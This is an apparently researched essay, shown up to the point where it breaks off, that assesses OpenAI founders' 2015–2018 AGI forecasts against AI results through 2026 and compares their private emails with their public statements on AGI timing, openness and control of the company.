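The word "consistently" makes this prediction harder to score, because single wins came well before a run of them. In July 2025 an OpenAI model nearly won the heuristic final of AtCoder, a Japanese contest site. Heuristic contests reward the best approximate answer to a problem too large to solve exactly. Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, beat the model by about 9.5%, according to heise online's *AI loses in coding duel*. OpenAI's models were not yet good enough to enter the other division, which requires exact solutions. That September, an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems of the ICPC world finals, a university contest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*.

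On 14 December 2025 an agent made by the Japanese company Sakana AI won an AtCoder heuristic contest against 804 people, using $1,300 of compute. Its earlier results were weaker, with places between 8th and 53rd, and its overall rating was about 66th on the site, according to CNews' *ИИ впервые победил всех людей-программистов на престижном международном соревновании* (2026).

The run of victories began in March 2026, when another system came first in three successive live rounds on Codeforces, a popular contest site, according to its developers. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reported that OpenAI won both AtCoder finals in July, including the division its models could not enter a year earlier. OpenAI solved all five of the problems with exact answers. The organizers had offered 600,000 yen to anyone who finished first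 and beat the AI.

The IOI, the olympiad for school students, took place the next month. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports that a specially trained system worked on the problems during the event, under the contestants' limits on time, internet access and submissions. It scored 535.4 out of 600. The human winner, Xu Qiwen, scored 498.27, a figure confirmed by *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (People's Daily, 2026).

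The AIs competed in exhibitions or as unofficial entrants, and developers had built some of them specifically for contests. But Sutskever predicted that AIs would win programming competitions, not that they would be good at all software work. His prediction had come true by August 2026, and arguably by March.

### The unproven theorem

Sutskever was writing about neural networks, and he clearly meant his prediction about mathematics to apply to them. Taken literally, the prediction had come true before he made it. In 1996 a program called EQP, which William McCune had written at Argonne National Laboratory, proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since the 1930s. EQP searched through logical deductions using rules that McCune gave it and, unlike a neural network, did not learn.

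In December 2023, DeepMind researchers used a language model to find "cap sets" (collections of points with no three in a line) that were, in some cases, larger than any mathematicians had found. This new result improved a bound on an old problem but left the main question open.

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* made a much stronger claim, releasing 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. OpenAI warned that results without such a proof could contain errors. For the others, a mathematician still has to check that the formal statement means the same as the original problem. With so many manuscripts, it would be surprising if none settled a long-standing question, so October 2026 is a reasonable provisional date. A stricter judge would wait for independent mathematicians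 to accept a particular proof.

### Has anyone solved robotics?

The robotics prediction is the clearest miss among the three-year predictions. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) reviewed robots on specific jobs and found that companies already use autonomous robots to deliver food, carry goods around warehouses and pick items of different weights and fragility. Warehouse picking can be more than 99% reliable because the company can design the building around the robot. But no robot could assemble IKEA furniture, and those that could turn a key or do similar precise work were several times slower than people and had rarely been tried on unfamiliar objects. Laundry folding and tidying were closest to working in ordinary homes.

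General-purpose models still struggle to control robots. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, by letting it control robot arms directly. With real robots and no prior examples, it succeeded in 40% of attempts. On simulated tasks that required precise turning and alignment, its success rate was 11.1%. The following month, *Mind2Act World* (2026) tested a range of systems on thirty manipulation tasks. Eight of the tasks were not completed by any system in any of 56,700 attempts.

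In January 2018 Karpathy told Musk that Tesla could sell many cars with "a functioning full self-driving solution in ~2-3 years". Tesla did not have one by that deadline. In October 2020 it gave a small group of customers a test version that drove on city streets, but they had to be ready to take over at any moment. The technology was possible in one mapped area by then, since Google's sister company Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix that same month.

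### Has AGI arrived?

Sutskever's forecast had no latest date, so the passing of July 2025 does not refute it, but it does count against anyone who took 2023–2025 as the likely time. In a later interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Sutskever called the time until AGI "a hard question to answer" and hesitated to give a number. In a second interview, in November 2025, he said he expected AI that learns like a person and becomes superhuman in five to twenty years, or between 2030 and 2045. That is a higher bar than AGI, but he plainly did not think his old forecast had come true on time.

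The best argument for calling the systems of 2026 AGI is their breadth. Most people could not win a programming contest, write a publishable proof or answer graduate-level science questions, and leading models can do all of these. Stanford HAI (2026), which publishes the annual AI Index, reported that such models did at least as well as people at competition mathematics and PhD-level science questions. Agents' success rate on Terminal-Bench, a test of practical computer tasks, had risen from 20% to 77.3% in a year. Even Astra's 40% result with real robots supports this argument, because OpenAI had not trained a separate system to control the arms. Someone in 2017 who saw one program do all of this might well have called it AGI. If AGI means AI as capable as people across most *intellectual* work, a system can qualify even if it controls robots poorly.

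Opponents reply that most intellectual work is unlike a contest problem, which is fully stated, takes hours and has an answer that a computer can score. An employee has to work out what the problem is, remember what happened last month and notice when a plan has stopped making sense. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025, Sutskever compared AI models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes excellent at contests, but not necessarily a better programmer in general. *Ilya Sutskever Spills the Beans on AGI* also quotes him as finding it "very confusing" that models did so well on tests while their economic effect lagged far behind.

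Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* also supports this side, reporting that agents fail about one in three attempts on structured tests. It mostly describes systems from 2025, and newer models have improved quickly, so that rate is probably out of date. The argument about learning on the job is more durable because higher test scores don't address it.

The case that AI has not met the definition still looks somewhat stronger. AI can now beat experts at many self-contained intellectual tasks, but the definition requires most intellectual work, and few people's jobs consist of self-contained tasks. OpenAI's Charter sets a harder standard in one respect, because the final version dropped the word "creative" from the draft's definition and refers to "most economically valuable work", which could include physical jobs.

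The definition of AGI affects the score less than one might expect. If AGI arrived with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Sutskever's early window closed only 14 months too soon, and Brockman was right with more than a year to spare. If AGI has not arrived, Brockman's claim remains open until 31 January 2028. Even if that date passes without AGI, he would not strictly be wrong, since he wrote that AGI "can" happen by then.

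### Is there a pattern?

The founders said little about the order in which the milestones would arrive, so they deserve little credit for getting the order right while missing the dates. Sutskever gave his three-year milestones a single deadline, without indicating which would come first. He correctly expected convincing chatbots to arrive before a system passed the Turing test. He also expected all the milestones to come before AGI. If AGI arrived next year, he would probably be wrong about that, because robotics would not yet be completely solved.

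Software did progress faster than robotics, relative to the predictions. The fairest comparison is between the Dota bot and the robot hand, because OpenAI trained both by trial and error in simulation and used the same learning code for the hand as for its five-against-five Dota team. The one-against-one bot took two months from 12 June 2017 to reach the top, instead of the predicted one. The physical hand took almost 27 months from 20 July, instead of a little over two. Programming contests took about nine years instead of three, so their delay was in between, relative to the prediction. A game bot can train for years of simulated time in the same game it will compete in, but a hand trained in simulation has to work in the physical world.

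But adversarial examples and AI safety are largely software problems, and OpenAI missed those deadlines too. The founders did fairly well at predicting impressive performances, such as beating a champion or producing good text, but badly when they predicted that no failures would remain, as with "all humans", "no longer exploitable" and "completely solved". This distinction fits the cases better. Sutskever seems to have assumed that a system that usually worked would soon always work, but the last few failures took much longer to remove than the first ones.

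None of this shows how good the founders were at forecasting. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 70% of the things they give a 70% chance happen, and checking that requires many predictions with probabilities attached. Musk gave probabilities for only two things, DeepMind succeeding and OpenAI staying relevant without a dramatic change. Sutskever wrote "should" and "will" instead of giving probabilities. Lawyers and publicists also chose which messages to release for reasons unrelated to testing forecasts. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes only two of Sutskever's bi-weekly updates, from a series that was meant to continue, and any unreleased updates may contain better or worse predictions.

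The four milestones that he expected AI to reach by July 2020 are too small a sample to show much about his judgment. If he privately gave each a 60% chance and they were independent, he should have expected about an 18% chance that at most one would arrive on time, so a record like his would not be very surprising. If he gave each a 90% chance, that chance would be 0.4%, and he would look badly overconfident. But the milestones were not independent. He expected all of them partly because he thought hardware would become ten times faster every year, so when it did not, they were likely to be late together.

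## What did the founders tell the public about AGI in the same years?

The founders told the public that AGI was possible and might come sooner than most people thought, but they usually left out the dates. Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever each gave a number of years in private, then made much the same claim in public without one. Elon Musk's public warnings were as alarming as his emails, but the date he gave publicly was later than his private odds on DeepMind might suggest. Sam Altman was more specific in public than in his released messages, none of which contains a date. OpenAI was less candid about how open it would be. Its leaders agreed in January 2016 that they would share less of their science as AGI approached, but OpenAI did not publish that expectation in its own name until April 2018.

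| Founder | Private statement | Comparable public statement | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | May 2015: almost certainly nobody can stop AI | December 2017: most guesses run from 2025 to 2075, and it will probably come sooner than people think | More specific in public |
| Musk | February 2016: DeepMind has a 10% to 50% chance of a "deep mind" by 2018–2019 | June 2017: AI will outdo people at everything around 2030 to 2040 | More alarming in private, but the two can be consistent |
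| Sutskever | July 2017: AGI in 2023–2025 at the earliest | November 2018: near-term AGI is a serious possibility | Similar claim, no date in public |
| Brockman | January 2018: he and Sutskever can convince people that AGI can happen within ten years | June 2018: nobody can rule AGI out | Similar claim, no date in public |

### What AI researchers expected

In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before, and 352 replied. The survey question was when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is a higher bar than AGI. The combined answers implied a 10% chance by 2025 and a 50% chance by 2061. Asking some respondents about the automation of every occupation instead of every task moved the date for a 50% chance to 2138.

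Sutskever's private dates look less extreme beside these answers. The early end of his forecast, 2023–2025, is close to the year by which the researchers as a group saw a 10% chance. If he meant a 10% chance, his view was close to typical for his field, but he probably meant a higher one, because he was confident that the missing algorithm would follow within a few years of the hardware. Brockman's claim that AGI *can* happen by January 2028 was consistent with a typical respondent's answers.

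Musk's estimate was much further from the researchers'. He gave a single company at least a 10% chance of reaching AGI by February 2019, about six years before the date by which the surveyed researchers gave the whole world a 10% chance.

### The launch post

OpenAI announced itself on 11 December 2015 in a post signed by Brockman and Sutskever. "It's hard to predict when human-level AI might come within reach," OpenAI (2015) wrote, citing AI's surprising history. Researchers had once expected that a machine able to play chess would teach them how to build general intelligence, but found that it mostly needed to search through a huge number of moves. OpenAI was bolder about how capable AI could become, writing that in the extreme case it would match people on "virtually every intellectual task".

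The released messages from those months are consistent with this caution. Altman had been sure in May that AI was coming but did not say when, and in February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that the field lacked key ideas. OpenAI also wrote that it expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of its promised $1 billion in the next few years. By July 2017 Sutskever thought AGI might take up to $10 billion in hardware, so his private view had changed considerably since the launch.

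The founders discussed how strong the post should be. In November Brockman told Musk that he didn't want to "pull any punches" and would be comfortable with a stronger message, according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. He wanted the post to appeal mostly to researchers. Musk wanted the public to root for OpenAI as well, but three days before the launch he wrote that the "whole point of this release is to attract top talent". A careful sentence about timing would have suited the scientists the post was meant to recruit.

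### Brockman before Congress

Brockman's tone changed between his two appearances before Congress. In November 2016 he told a Senate subcommittee that "advanced AI has seemed just around the corner for decades". In his written evidence, *Statement of Greg Brockman*, he described a move from narrow AI systems to general ones but did not estimate how long it would take. His only private numerical estimate dates from fourteen months later, so he may have changed his mind in between.

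On 26 June 2018 he told two House subcommittees that AGI might be "in reach sooner than commonly expected". Less than five months earlier, he had told Musk about the people he and Sutskever could convince. The public phrase is weaker than it sounds, because AGI in 2050 would count as sooner if the common expectation was something like the survey's 2061.

Brockman had avoided a direct question about timing in an interview published the day before. The interviewer in VentureBeat's *OpenAI cofounder Greg Brockman on the transformative potential of artificial general intelligence* (2018) asked how far away human-level AI was and whether existing methods could produce it. He objected to the framing and talked about data, compute and algorithms instead. Brockman said nobody knew yet whether the simple ideas behind current systems would break down, and that "we're in a bit of a fog".

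Congress did get most of the reasoning behind the private forecast. In his written statement, *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, Brockman cited OpenAI's finding that the compute in the largest training runs was growing about tenfold a year, and he expected substantial increases for at least five more years. Sutskever's email had relied on much the same rate. Both men pointed to new kinds of chips, which more than 45 start-ups tracked by OpenAI were building. Brockman also credited the use of many computers at once.

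Brockman then stopped short of Sutskever's conclusion, writing that OpenAI did not know whether the extra compute would be enough for AGI and that it seemed "unwise to be too confident in either direction".

Brockman's view was still unusual. In the hearing transcript, the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Representative Daniel Lipinski asked him why he thought AGI could come so much sooner than others expected. Tim Persons, chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office, had just testified that AGI was unlikely "for decades if at all", and the chairwoman, Barbara Comstock, had said much the same in her opening remarks. Brockman answered that the growth in compute didn't mean AGI would happen soon. "It means that we can't rule it out," he said, and he expected that uncertainty to last for the next five years.

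Taken literally, this is hardly different from what Brockman had told Musk, since anyone who can't rule out AGI within five years can't rule it out within ten. But when Lipinski asked, Brockman gave the subcommittees no year, and he did not tell them that Sutskever had put the earliest date at 2023. His main advice was that governments should measure progress in AI so that they could plan with "forecasts rather than intuition", but he did not mention the forecast he had received a year earlier.

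Brockman had some good reasons to keep quiet. Sutskever's dates were one man's guess at the early end of a range, and Brockman may not have shared them. He told Congress that he recommended "neither panic nor a lack of caution", and naming a year as close as 2023 could have caused panic. Still, potential donors and investors had heard an estimate of about ten years by January, and he could have told Congress the same thing with the same warnings.

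### Sutskever's "serious possibility"

On an early mission page, probably published around the time of Sutskever's email, OpenAI wrote that AGI "will be the most significant technology ever created by humans". OpenAI treated AGI as certain to arrive but gave no year. The page is undated, but OpenAI put its full-time staff at 60 and Sutskever had counted 55 in July 2017, so the two are probably only months apart.

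In November 2018, Sutskever came close to repeating his private view in public. At the AI Frontiers conference in California, he reviewed six years of progress in neural networks and concluded that people should take near-term AGI as a serious possibility. This claim was about as strong as the one in his email to Musk sixteen months earlier, which referred to an "actual chance" of AGI. Attentive listeners would have understood that he was thinking in years rather than generations, but they could not have worked out how many years he expected it to take.

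Sutskever and Brockman were vaguer again in March 2019, when they announced the capped-profit company. In *The OpenAI Mission*, a post on Brockman's blog, one of them recalls realizing that AGI might become a reality "on a timescale relevant to my lifetime". The writer is probably Sutskever, because he also remembers watching deep learning grow from a marginal subfield, and Brockman had come to AI from a payments company. The writer was in his early thirties, so the phrase would fit even if AGI arrived in 2060. This was safe to say publicly, but it left out almost everything that had made the July 2017 email striking.

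### Musk's warnings

In November 2014, before OpenAI existed, a comment by Musk appeared briefly on the website Edge. In it, he warned that something seriously dangerous could happen within five years, or ten at most. He reportedly had not meant the site to publish it. The five-year mark fell in November 2019, not long after the period for which he privately gave DeepMind a 10% to 50% chance of developing AGI. His public and private predictions therefore concerned roughly the same years, though a dangerous event need not involve AGI.

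In April 2016, almost ten weeks after he wrote down those odds, Musk drafted a reply for Maureen Dowd of *The New York Times*, who wanted his reaction to criticism from Mark Zuckerberg. He called powerful technology a double-edged sword and said that AI should not be "controlled by any one company or person". He did not mention DeepMind, its chances, or how soon he thought the danger might arrive.

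In June 2017, Musk publicly gave a date for something closer to AGI. After news reports covered the survey's forecast for machines that outperform people at everything, he replied on Twitter that 2060 was too late and that 2030 to 2040 was more likely. This range is partly consistent with his private odds. The low end of those odds is compatible with a 50% chance by about 2035, the middle of his public range, but the high end, a 50% chance by 2019, is not. Since he had told Sutskever that he preferred to overestimate competitors, the public date may be closer to what he expected.

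On 15 July 2017, three days after Sutskever emailed him dates for AGI, Musk told a meeting of American state governors that AI was a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization. He didn't mention the dates. Comstock quoted the remark at the House hearing a year later, along with Musk's claim that AI posed "vastly more risk" than North Korea.

Musk had posted the line about North Korea on 11 August 2017, the day OpenAI's bot beat Danylo Ishutin at Dota. That evening he asked the other founders to meet and wrote, "Time to make the next step for OpenAI. This is the triggering event." He probably meant the Dota win. So on the same day he publicly warned about AI and privately told his colleagues it was time to expand OpenAI. The two are compatible, because he wanted OpenAI to be the safer alternative to Google.

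### Altman's blog

Altman was blunter on his blog than in his first emails to Musk. In February 2015, three months before he proposed a laboratory, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He called it sloppy and dangerous thinking to assume that it would never come or was definitely very far off. When an interviewer asked him at OpenAI's launch whether its work could surpass human intelligence, he replied, "I expect that it will."

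Altman came closer to giving a date in December 2017, in a post called *The Merge*, about the point when people either join with machines or fall behind them. He wrote that most guesses in Silicon Valley seemed to fall between 2025 and 2075, and he thought it would probably happen sooner than most people expected. Working on OpenAI had shown him how closely breakthroughs followed increases in computing power, which was much the same reason Sutskever had given Musk that July.

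Altman was reporting other people's guesses, which spanned fifty years, so this is a weak forecast. It is still more specific about timing than anything in his released messages from 2015 to 2018. Nothing in them suggests that he was hiding an earlier date, although he may have discussed one in conversation.

### One word in the Charter

OpenAI dropped the word "creative" from its definition of AGI in the week between Altman's draft of 2 April 2018, which Musk answered with "Sounds fine", and the published Charter. The Charter defined AGI as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) quoted the shorter definition on 10 April, so OpenAI had made the change by the time it published the Charter. None of the released messages explains the change.

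The change made the definition broader, but not harder to meet in every respect. A system that beat people at most research, design and writing would be AGI under the draft, even if it could not stock a shelf. The final version would also require it to do a good deal of routine and physical work. But if routine work makes up most of what the economy values, a system could meet the final definition without being creative.

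Brockman interpreted it differently when he testified in June. He wrote that AGI would have to be unlike "our traditionally literal, uncreative computers", and his examples were starting companies, making business deals and writing books. When Representative Randy Weber asked him what counted as economically valuable work, he added cleaning up disaster sites. He seems to have imagined a system that could do both kinds of work, which is more than either version strictly requires.

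The published Charter also has an introduction that was not in the text Altman emailed. In it, OpenAI wrote that "the timeline to AGI remains uncertain". This was consistent with what Sutskever had told Musk, since he had given an early date but no latest one. But a reader in April 2018 could not have known that OpenAI thought AGI might arrive as early as 2023.

### How open did OpenAI mean to be?

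The launch post gave the impression that OpenAI would share nearly everything. Researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish" papers, blog posts and code, and OpenAI would share any patents with the world. Altman went further in his launch interview and said anything the group developed would be available to everyone.

He had been planning for exceptions since at least June 2015, when he told Musk that they would keep discussing which work to open-source and which to keep back. In October, according to The Verge, he proposed a safety board to act as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. On 20 November, three weeks before the launch, he wrote that the bylaws would require the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity. Readers who believed his newspaper interview would not have guessed that such a rule was under discussion.

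Sutskever was franker on 2 January 2016, three weeks after the launch, when he replied to Demis Hassabis's criticism of open publication. He wrote that the "open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI once somebody had built it, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short term and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied, "Yup", which casts some doubt on his later claim that he donated on condition that OpenAI's work be open source.

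Brockman was ready to concede part of this to the press within three months. In March 2016, a *Wired* fact checker asked whether OpenAI was giving away all of its research. Brockman sent Musk a draft answer saying that giving research away was the best approach in the short term, but "longer-term, this might not be the best approach". He gave the example of a potentially dangerous technology, which OpenAI might not share immediately, and added that OpenAI would always give away the benefits. Musk approved the wording.

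In his draft answer, Brockman was honest about the main point, but milder than Sutskever had been in his email. Sutskever expected that OpenAI would become less open about its science in general as AGI approached, while Brockman wrote that it might hold something back, and his example was a single dangerous technology that it would not release immediately. Brockman also left out recruitment, the least flattering part of the email, because it suggested that OpenAI was open partly to compete for staff.

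He was equally relaxed in private about other companies' secrecy. When Google's policy staff asked to speak to him in May 2016, he told Musk that he would reassure them. "We don't have a problem with people keeping things proprietary," he wrote, and added that OpenAI might earn revenue itself one day.

Brockman made the recruitment argument publicly that November, but about the whole industry. He told the Senate subcommittee, whose members were deciding what kind of research to support, that company laboratories published their basic research partly to attract top scientists, most of whom cared more about advancing society than about money. He recommended that the United States cooperate on open, basic research, and argued that openness had helped bring the world's AI experts to the country. His written statement left out the exception he had drafted for *Wired*. Of all his public statements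 on openness, this one differed most from what OpenAI's leaders had agreed in private.

In April 2018, 27 months after Sutskever's email, OpenAI closed most of the gap between its private and public positions on openness by publishing its Charter. It wrote that it still published most of its research but expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce how much it published in future. That sentence was already in the draft, so it was not a late concession. At the House hearing in June, Representative Debbie Lesko asked about spying and hacking, and Brockman replied that the field had grown out of universities and was used to publishing. He said laboratories were only beginning to discuss what was "too powerful and should be kept private".

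OpenAI acted on the new policy in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2 but withheld the full model because people might misuse it. The decision surprised many researchers, and some accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. OpenAI released the full model that November.

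## How far do the messages show what the founders really believed?

The messages are good evidence that the founders sincerely thought AGI might come early, but poor evidence that any of them expected it to. Most of the emails went to Musk, who was paying for much of OpenAI, and the public has seen only the ones someone had a reason to release. The founders' decisions in 2017 and 2018 are a useful check on what they wrote, because some of those decisions put money or control at risk.

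### Writing for Musk

On New Year's Day 2018, Sutskever thanked Musk in an email and called him the "most overwhelmingly competent person in the world", according to The Verge. Brockman told Musk the same day that it was an honor to work alongside him. Eight weeks earlier, Brockman had written in his journal that "the true answer is that we want him out". He may have admired Musk and still wanted him gone, but he clearly did not tell Musk everything he thought. The forecasts of AGI also went to Musk, so they may not show everything the founders believed.

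Sutskever gave his dates to Musk in a July 2017 email that asked for GPUs and staff, and he called funding the biggest piece outside OpenAI's direct control. Brockman's January 2018 remark about ten years is weaker evidence of what he believed, because it described what potential backers would accept. Altman could also exaggerate. GeekWire reported that in August 2017, while asking Microsoft for computing, he told Nadella the Dota project would be "the most impressive thing yet in the history of AI".

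Still, Sutskever also told Musk things that were unlikely to bring in money. When Musk suggested in 2016 that "concepts" didn't sound very hard to solve, Sutskever corrected him with a list of other unsolved problems. Even in the July 2017 email, he admitted that several key ideas were missing, which a pure sales pitch would probably have left out.

### What the lawyers left out

The lawyers chose which documents to offer at trial, though Judge Gonzalez Rogers's *Pretrial Order No 1 in Musk v. Altman* (2026) required both sides to publish each day's admitted exhibits by three in the afternoon. Lawyers also chose the evidence that came out in January 2026. GeekWire read more than 200 documents, many of them from that release, and described the latest batch as a partial record selected to support Musk's claims. OpenAI's December 2024 post was just as partisan. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle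 with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* described it as an attempt to show the company's side of the story.

Lawyers can also change a message's meaning by quoting only part of it. Musk's lawyers wrote in a court filing that he had insisted OpenAI remain "essentially [a] philanthropic endeavor". OpenAI then published more of the notes from the September 2017 call that the filing quoted. In the fuller notes, Musk did use those words, but he was asking how to "transition from non-profit to something which is essentially philanthropic endeavor" and is also a B-corp or C-corp, which are both kinds of for-profit company.

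Redactions also make the AGI forecasts harder to interpret. OpenAI blacked out the line just before Musk's odds on DeepMind. It also blacked out a passage in Altman's December 2018 update, between his hopes for a dialogue bot and his hope that unsupervised learning would lead to conceptual understanding. OpenAI announced GPT-2 two months later, so the missing passage may be about the research that mattered most, and Altman may have written there how far he thought it could go.

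It is mildly reassuring that no message has appeared in which Altman or Brockman dismissed AGI as a distant prospect. Thousands of pages of internal documents came out in court, according to TechCentral's *Greg Brockman's diary takes centre stage in Musk vs OpenAI* (2026). Such a message would have helped Musk's lawyers, who wanted to show that the two men had used a noble mission to get his money. But the lawyers were mainly looking for broken promises about the nonprofit, so they might have passed over one.

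### Conversations that nobody wrote down

In the same December 2018 update, Altman offered to discuss fundraising and OpenAI's "evolving hardware thoughts" with Musk. He preferred not to put either subject in an email and suggested meeting at OpenAI's office. Sutskever's 2017 dates depended on hardware, so if the founders had revised those dates by the end of 2018, they would probably have explained why in a conversation like this one.

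The founders had been saving some discussions for calls and meetings for some time. Sutskever had an idea for getting exclusive access to chips from the start-up Cerebras, but told Musk in July 2017 that it was "best to discuss on a call". Nine days later Musk had a "tentative game plan" for changing OpenAI's course, which he also saved for a conversation. After the Dota win in August, he asked for a meeting the next day. In each case the emails show that the founders planned to talk, but not what they said.

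LessWrong readers commenting on *OpenAI Email Archives from Musk v. Altman* have drawn opposite conclusions from these gaps. One thought that no rational discussion had taken place anywhere and that even the people at the top were improvising. Another called this overstated. Musk and Altman had both read *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book about AI more capable than people, and both had met Bostrom by the end of 2015. The second reader has the better case, since Altman's blog posts from early 2015 show that he had thought about AGI at length before he wrote to Musk. However, none of this evidence includes a date by which either man expected AGI.

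### The fight over control

The 2017 negotiation over a for-profit company is the best test of whether the founders acted on their beliefs. By that summer Musk, Brockman and Sutskever agreed that OpenAI needed such a company, but they had not settled who would control it.

They met in late August. Musk had just given each of his co-founders a Tesla Model 3, and Brockman testified that he thought Musk was buttering them up while Musk and Altman competed for their support. Sutskever had commissioned a painting of a Tesla as a present for Musk. *How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman* reports that the friendly mood ended when the others rejected Musk's demand for control. On 28 August Zilis told Musk about Brockman and Sutskever's "non-negotiable" condition that nobody should have absolute control of AGI. Musk called this "very annoying" and told her to encourage them to start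 their own company.

The founders kept negotiating anyway. On 4 September Zilis told Brockman that Musk sounded fairly firm about holding 50–60% of the shares. Brockman and Sutskever gave way, and that month they proposed giving Musk 51.2%, with 11% each for themselves and Altman. On 13 September Musk asked that the first investors, of whom he would be by far the largest, appoint four directors. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but he expected the board to grow to 12 members, or probably 16 "if this board really ends up deciding the fate of the world". On a board of 16, his influence would be 25%. Two days later his wealth manager registered the new company.

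Musk's remark about the fate of the world is a small sign that he took AGI seriously, because he was adjusting the size of a board to allow for it. OpenAI claims that he surprised the others by talking about his children controlling AGI after him. But the conversation was unrecorded, and OpenAI, as a defendant, had a strong reason to make him sound eager for power.

Brockman and Sutskever were about to make a final commitment on 19 September when they changed their minds. The next day Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts", signed by both him and Brockman. They admitted that they had held back several concerns because they were afraid of losing Musk and Altman as partners. They told Musk that his terms gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said he did not want that control, but they thought he might keep it once OpenAI made real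 progress. As evidence, they pointed out that he said he hated being chief executive but insisted on the job so that everyone would know who was in charge.

They had doubts about Altman too. They did not understand why he wanted to be chief executive, and they asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?"

Musk replied nine minutes after the email that he had had enough. He said he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to stay, and that "discussions are over". Altman wrote that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit, but he was less positive in private. Zilis told Musk that Altman had lost a lot of trust in Brockman and Sutskever and planned to take ten days away from OpenAI to decide how much he wanted to work with them.

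### Too hubristic to plan for

In "Honest Thoughts", Brockman and Sutskever also admitted they had not seriously considered "the implications of success", because it had seemed "so hubristic". They had let the prospect of a financial return in two to three years guide their decisions. They compared this attitude to that of AI experts who ignore safety "because they don't really believe that they'll build AGI".

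Ten weeks earlier, Sutskever had told Musk that AGI might be six to eight years away and that OpenAI, with enough funding, had a real chance of "setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born". If he and Brockman had been confident of this, they would probably have worked out who would control the result before being ready to accept Musk's terms. They were planning for a successful start-up, with its first returns arriving before Sutskever thought there could be enough compute for AGI.

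But Sutskever may still have believed his forecast when he made it. "Success" meant OpenAI's success, so the hubris may have been in supposing that OpenAI would be the one to build AGI. Someone could expect AGI by 2025 and assume that DeepMind would build it first. People also often fail to act on what they believe.

Brockman and Sutskever may also have been too hard on themselves. Three weeks earlier, they had called a limit on any one person's control of AGI non-negotiable, so they had given the subject some thought. By their own account, though, they were then ready to sweep it "under the rug" while Altman refused to give way. They were also backing out of a deal at the last moment, and confessing to carelessness was more tactful than telling Musk that they had never trusted him.

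Brockman and Sutskever put much of OpenAI's funding at risk when they refused Musk's terms. In notes from that November, Brockman recorded Musk saying that he had not expected to provide 70% of OpenAI's cash contributions. Brockman and Sutskever wrote that they were willing to give up shares and personal control to work with him, but not to let him control AGI. Their refusal is some of the strongest evidence that they thought AGI might really happen.

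They also had more ordinary reasons to refuse. In August Brockman had written that a split was "the only chance we have to get out from Elon", and he was wondering about his own fortune. Few founders would want to give a difficult partner complete control of any company.

### Staff, chips and $10 billion

OpenAI's growth plans are also consistent with an early date for AGI. Six months after Sutskever asked for a staff of 200 by January 2020, Brockman proposed tripling the staff each year, from 100 at the end of 2018 to 900 at the end of 2020. That peak would have come just before 2021, the first year in which Sutskever thought there could be enough compute for AGI. But Brockman did not connect his plan to that date, and many ambitious start-ups hope to triple in size every year.

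The founders were ready to spend a large part of OpenAI's income on computing. Sutskever's 5,000 GPUs would have cost up to $18 million to buy and run for the first year, more than half of the roughly $33 million OpenAI took in during 2017. For the Dota project, Altman wanted far more computing from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. He estimated its value at "something like $300 million at Azure list prices", according to Windows Central's *Microsoft feared that OpenAI might jump to Amazon and badmouth Azure*. That was about nine times OpenAI's income for the year, though he hoped for a steep discount. When Microsoft declined, OpenAI bought the computing from Google.

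The founders kept pursuing Cerebras after the July email. The day after Sutskever wrote it, Brockman and Musk discussed a possible merger with the company. By September, Brockman and Sutskever were worried that Musk would have Tesla buy Cerebras, because Tesla's duty to its shareholders might conflict with OpenAI's mission. The interest in faster chips was real, but it may have been partly financial. At the trial, Musk's lawyers questioned Brockman about his financial stake in Cerebras, according to *OpenAI's president does "all the things," except answer a question*. If he already had that stake in 2017, he had a personal reason to favor the deal.

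The founders used Sutskever's cost estimate for AGI for longer than they used his dates. He had estimated in July that the hardware would cost less than $10 billion. In November, according to Brockman's notes, Musk predicted that donors would "run to the hills" when they saw that figure. OpenAI says Musk nevertheless agreed in mid-January 2018 to raise $10 billion through an initial coin offering, a sale of digital tokens to the public. Musk had dropped the idea by the end of the month, and Brockman said that he and his colleagues had also turned against it. The founders therefore planned around Sutskever's figure for half a year, but they could have done so without accepting his timetable, because AGI might cost $10 billion whether it took eight years or thirty.

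Brockman's journal also casts doubt on the urgency of the July email. On 6 November he wrote that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster". He may only have meant that OpenAI could not hire people or install machines any faster that year. But he had no reason to exaggerate in a private note, and he didn't sound as if he thought every month of delay brought Google closer to winning.

### The 2018 term sheet

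On 31 August 2018, Altman emailed Musk the terms for investors in the planned for-profit company. In a box at the top, OpenAI warned investors that they could lose their money and should treat any investment "in the spirit of a donation". It added that it might be hard to know "what role money will play in a post-AGI world". Further down, OpenAI wrote that it might never make a profit and had no obligation to.

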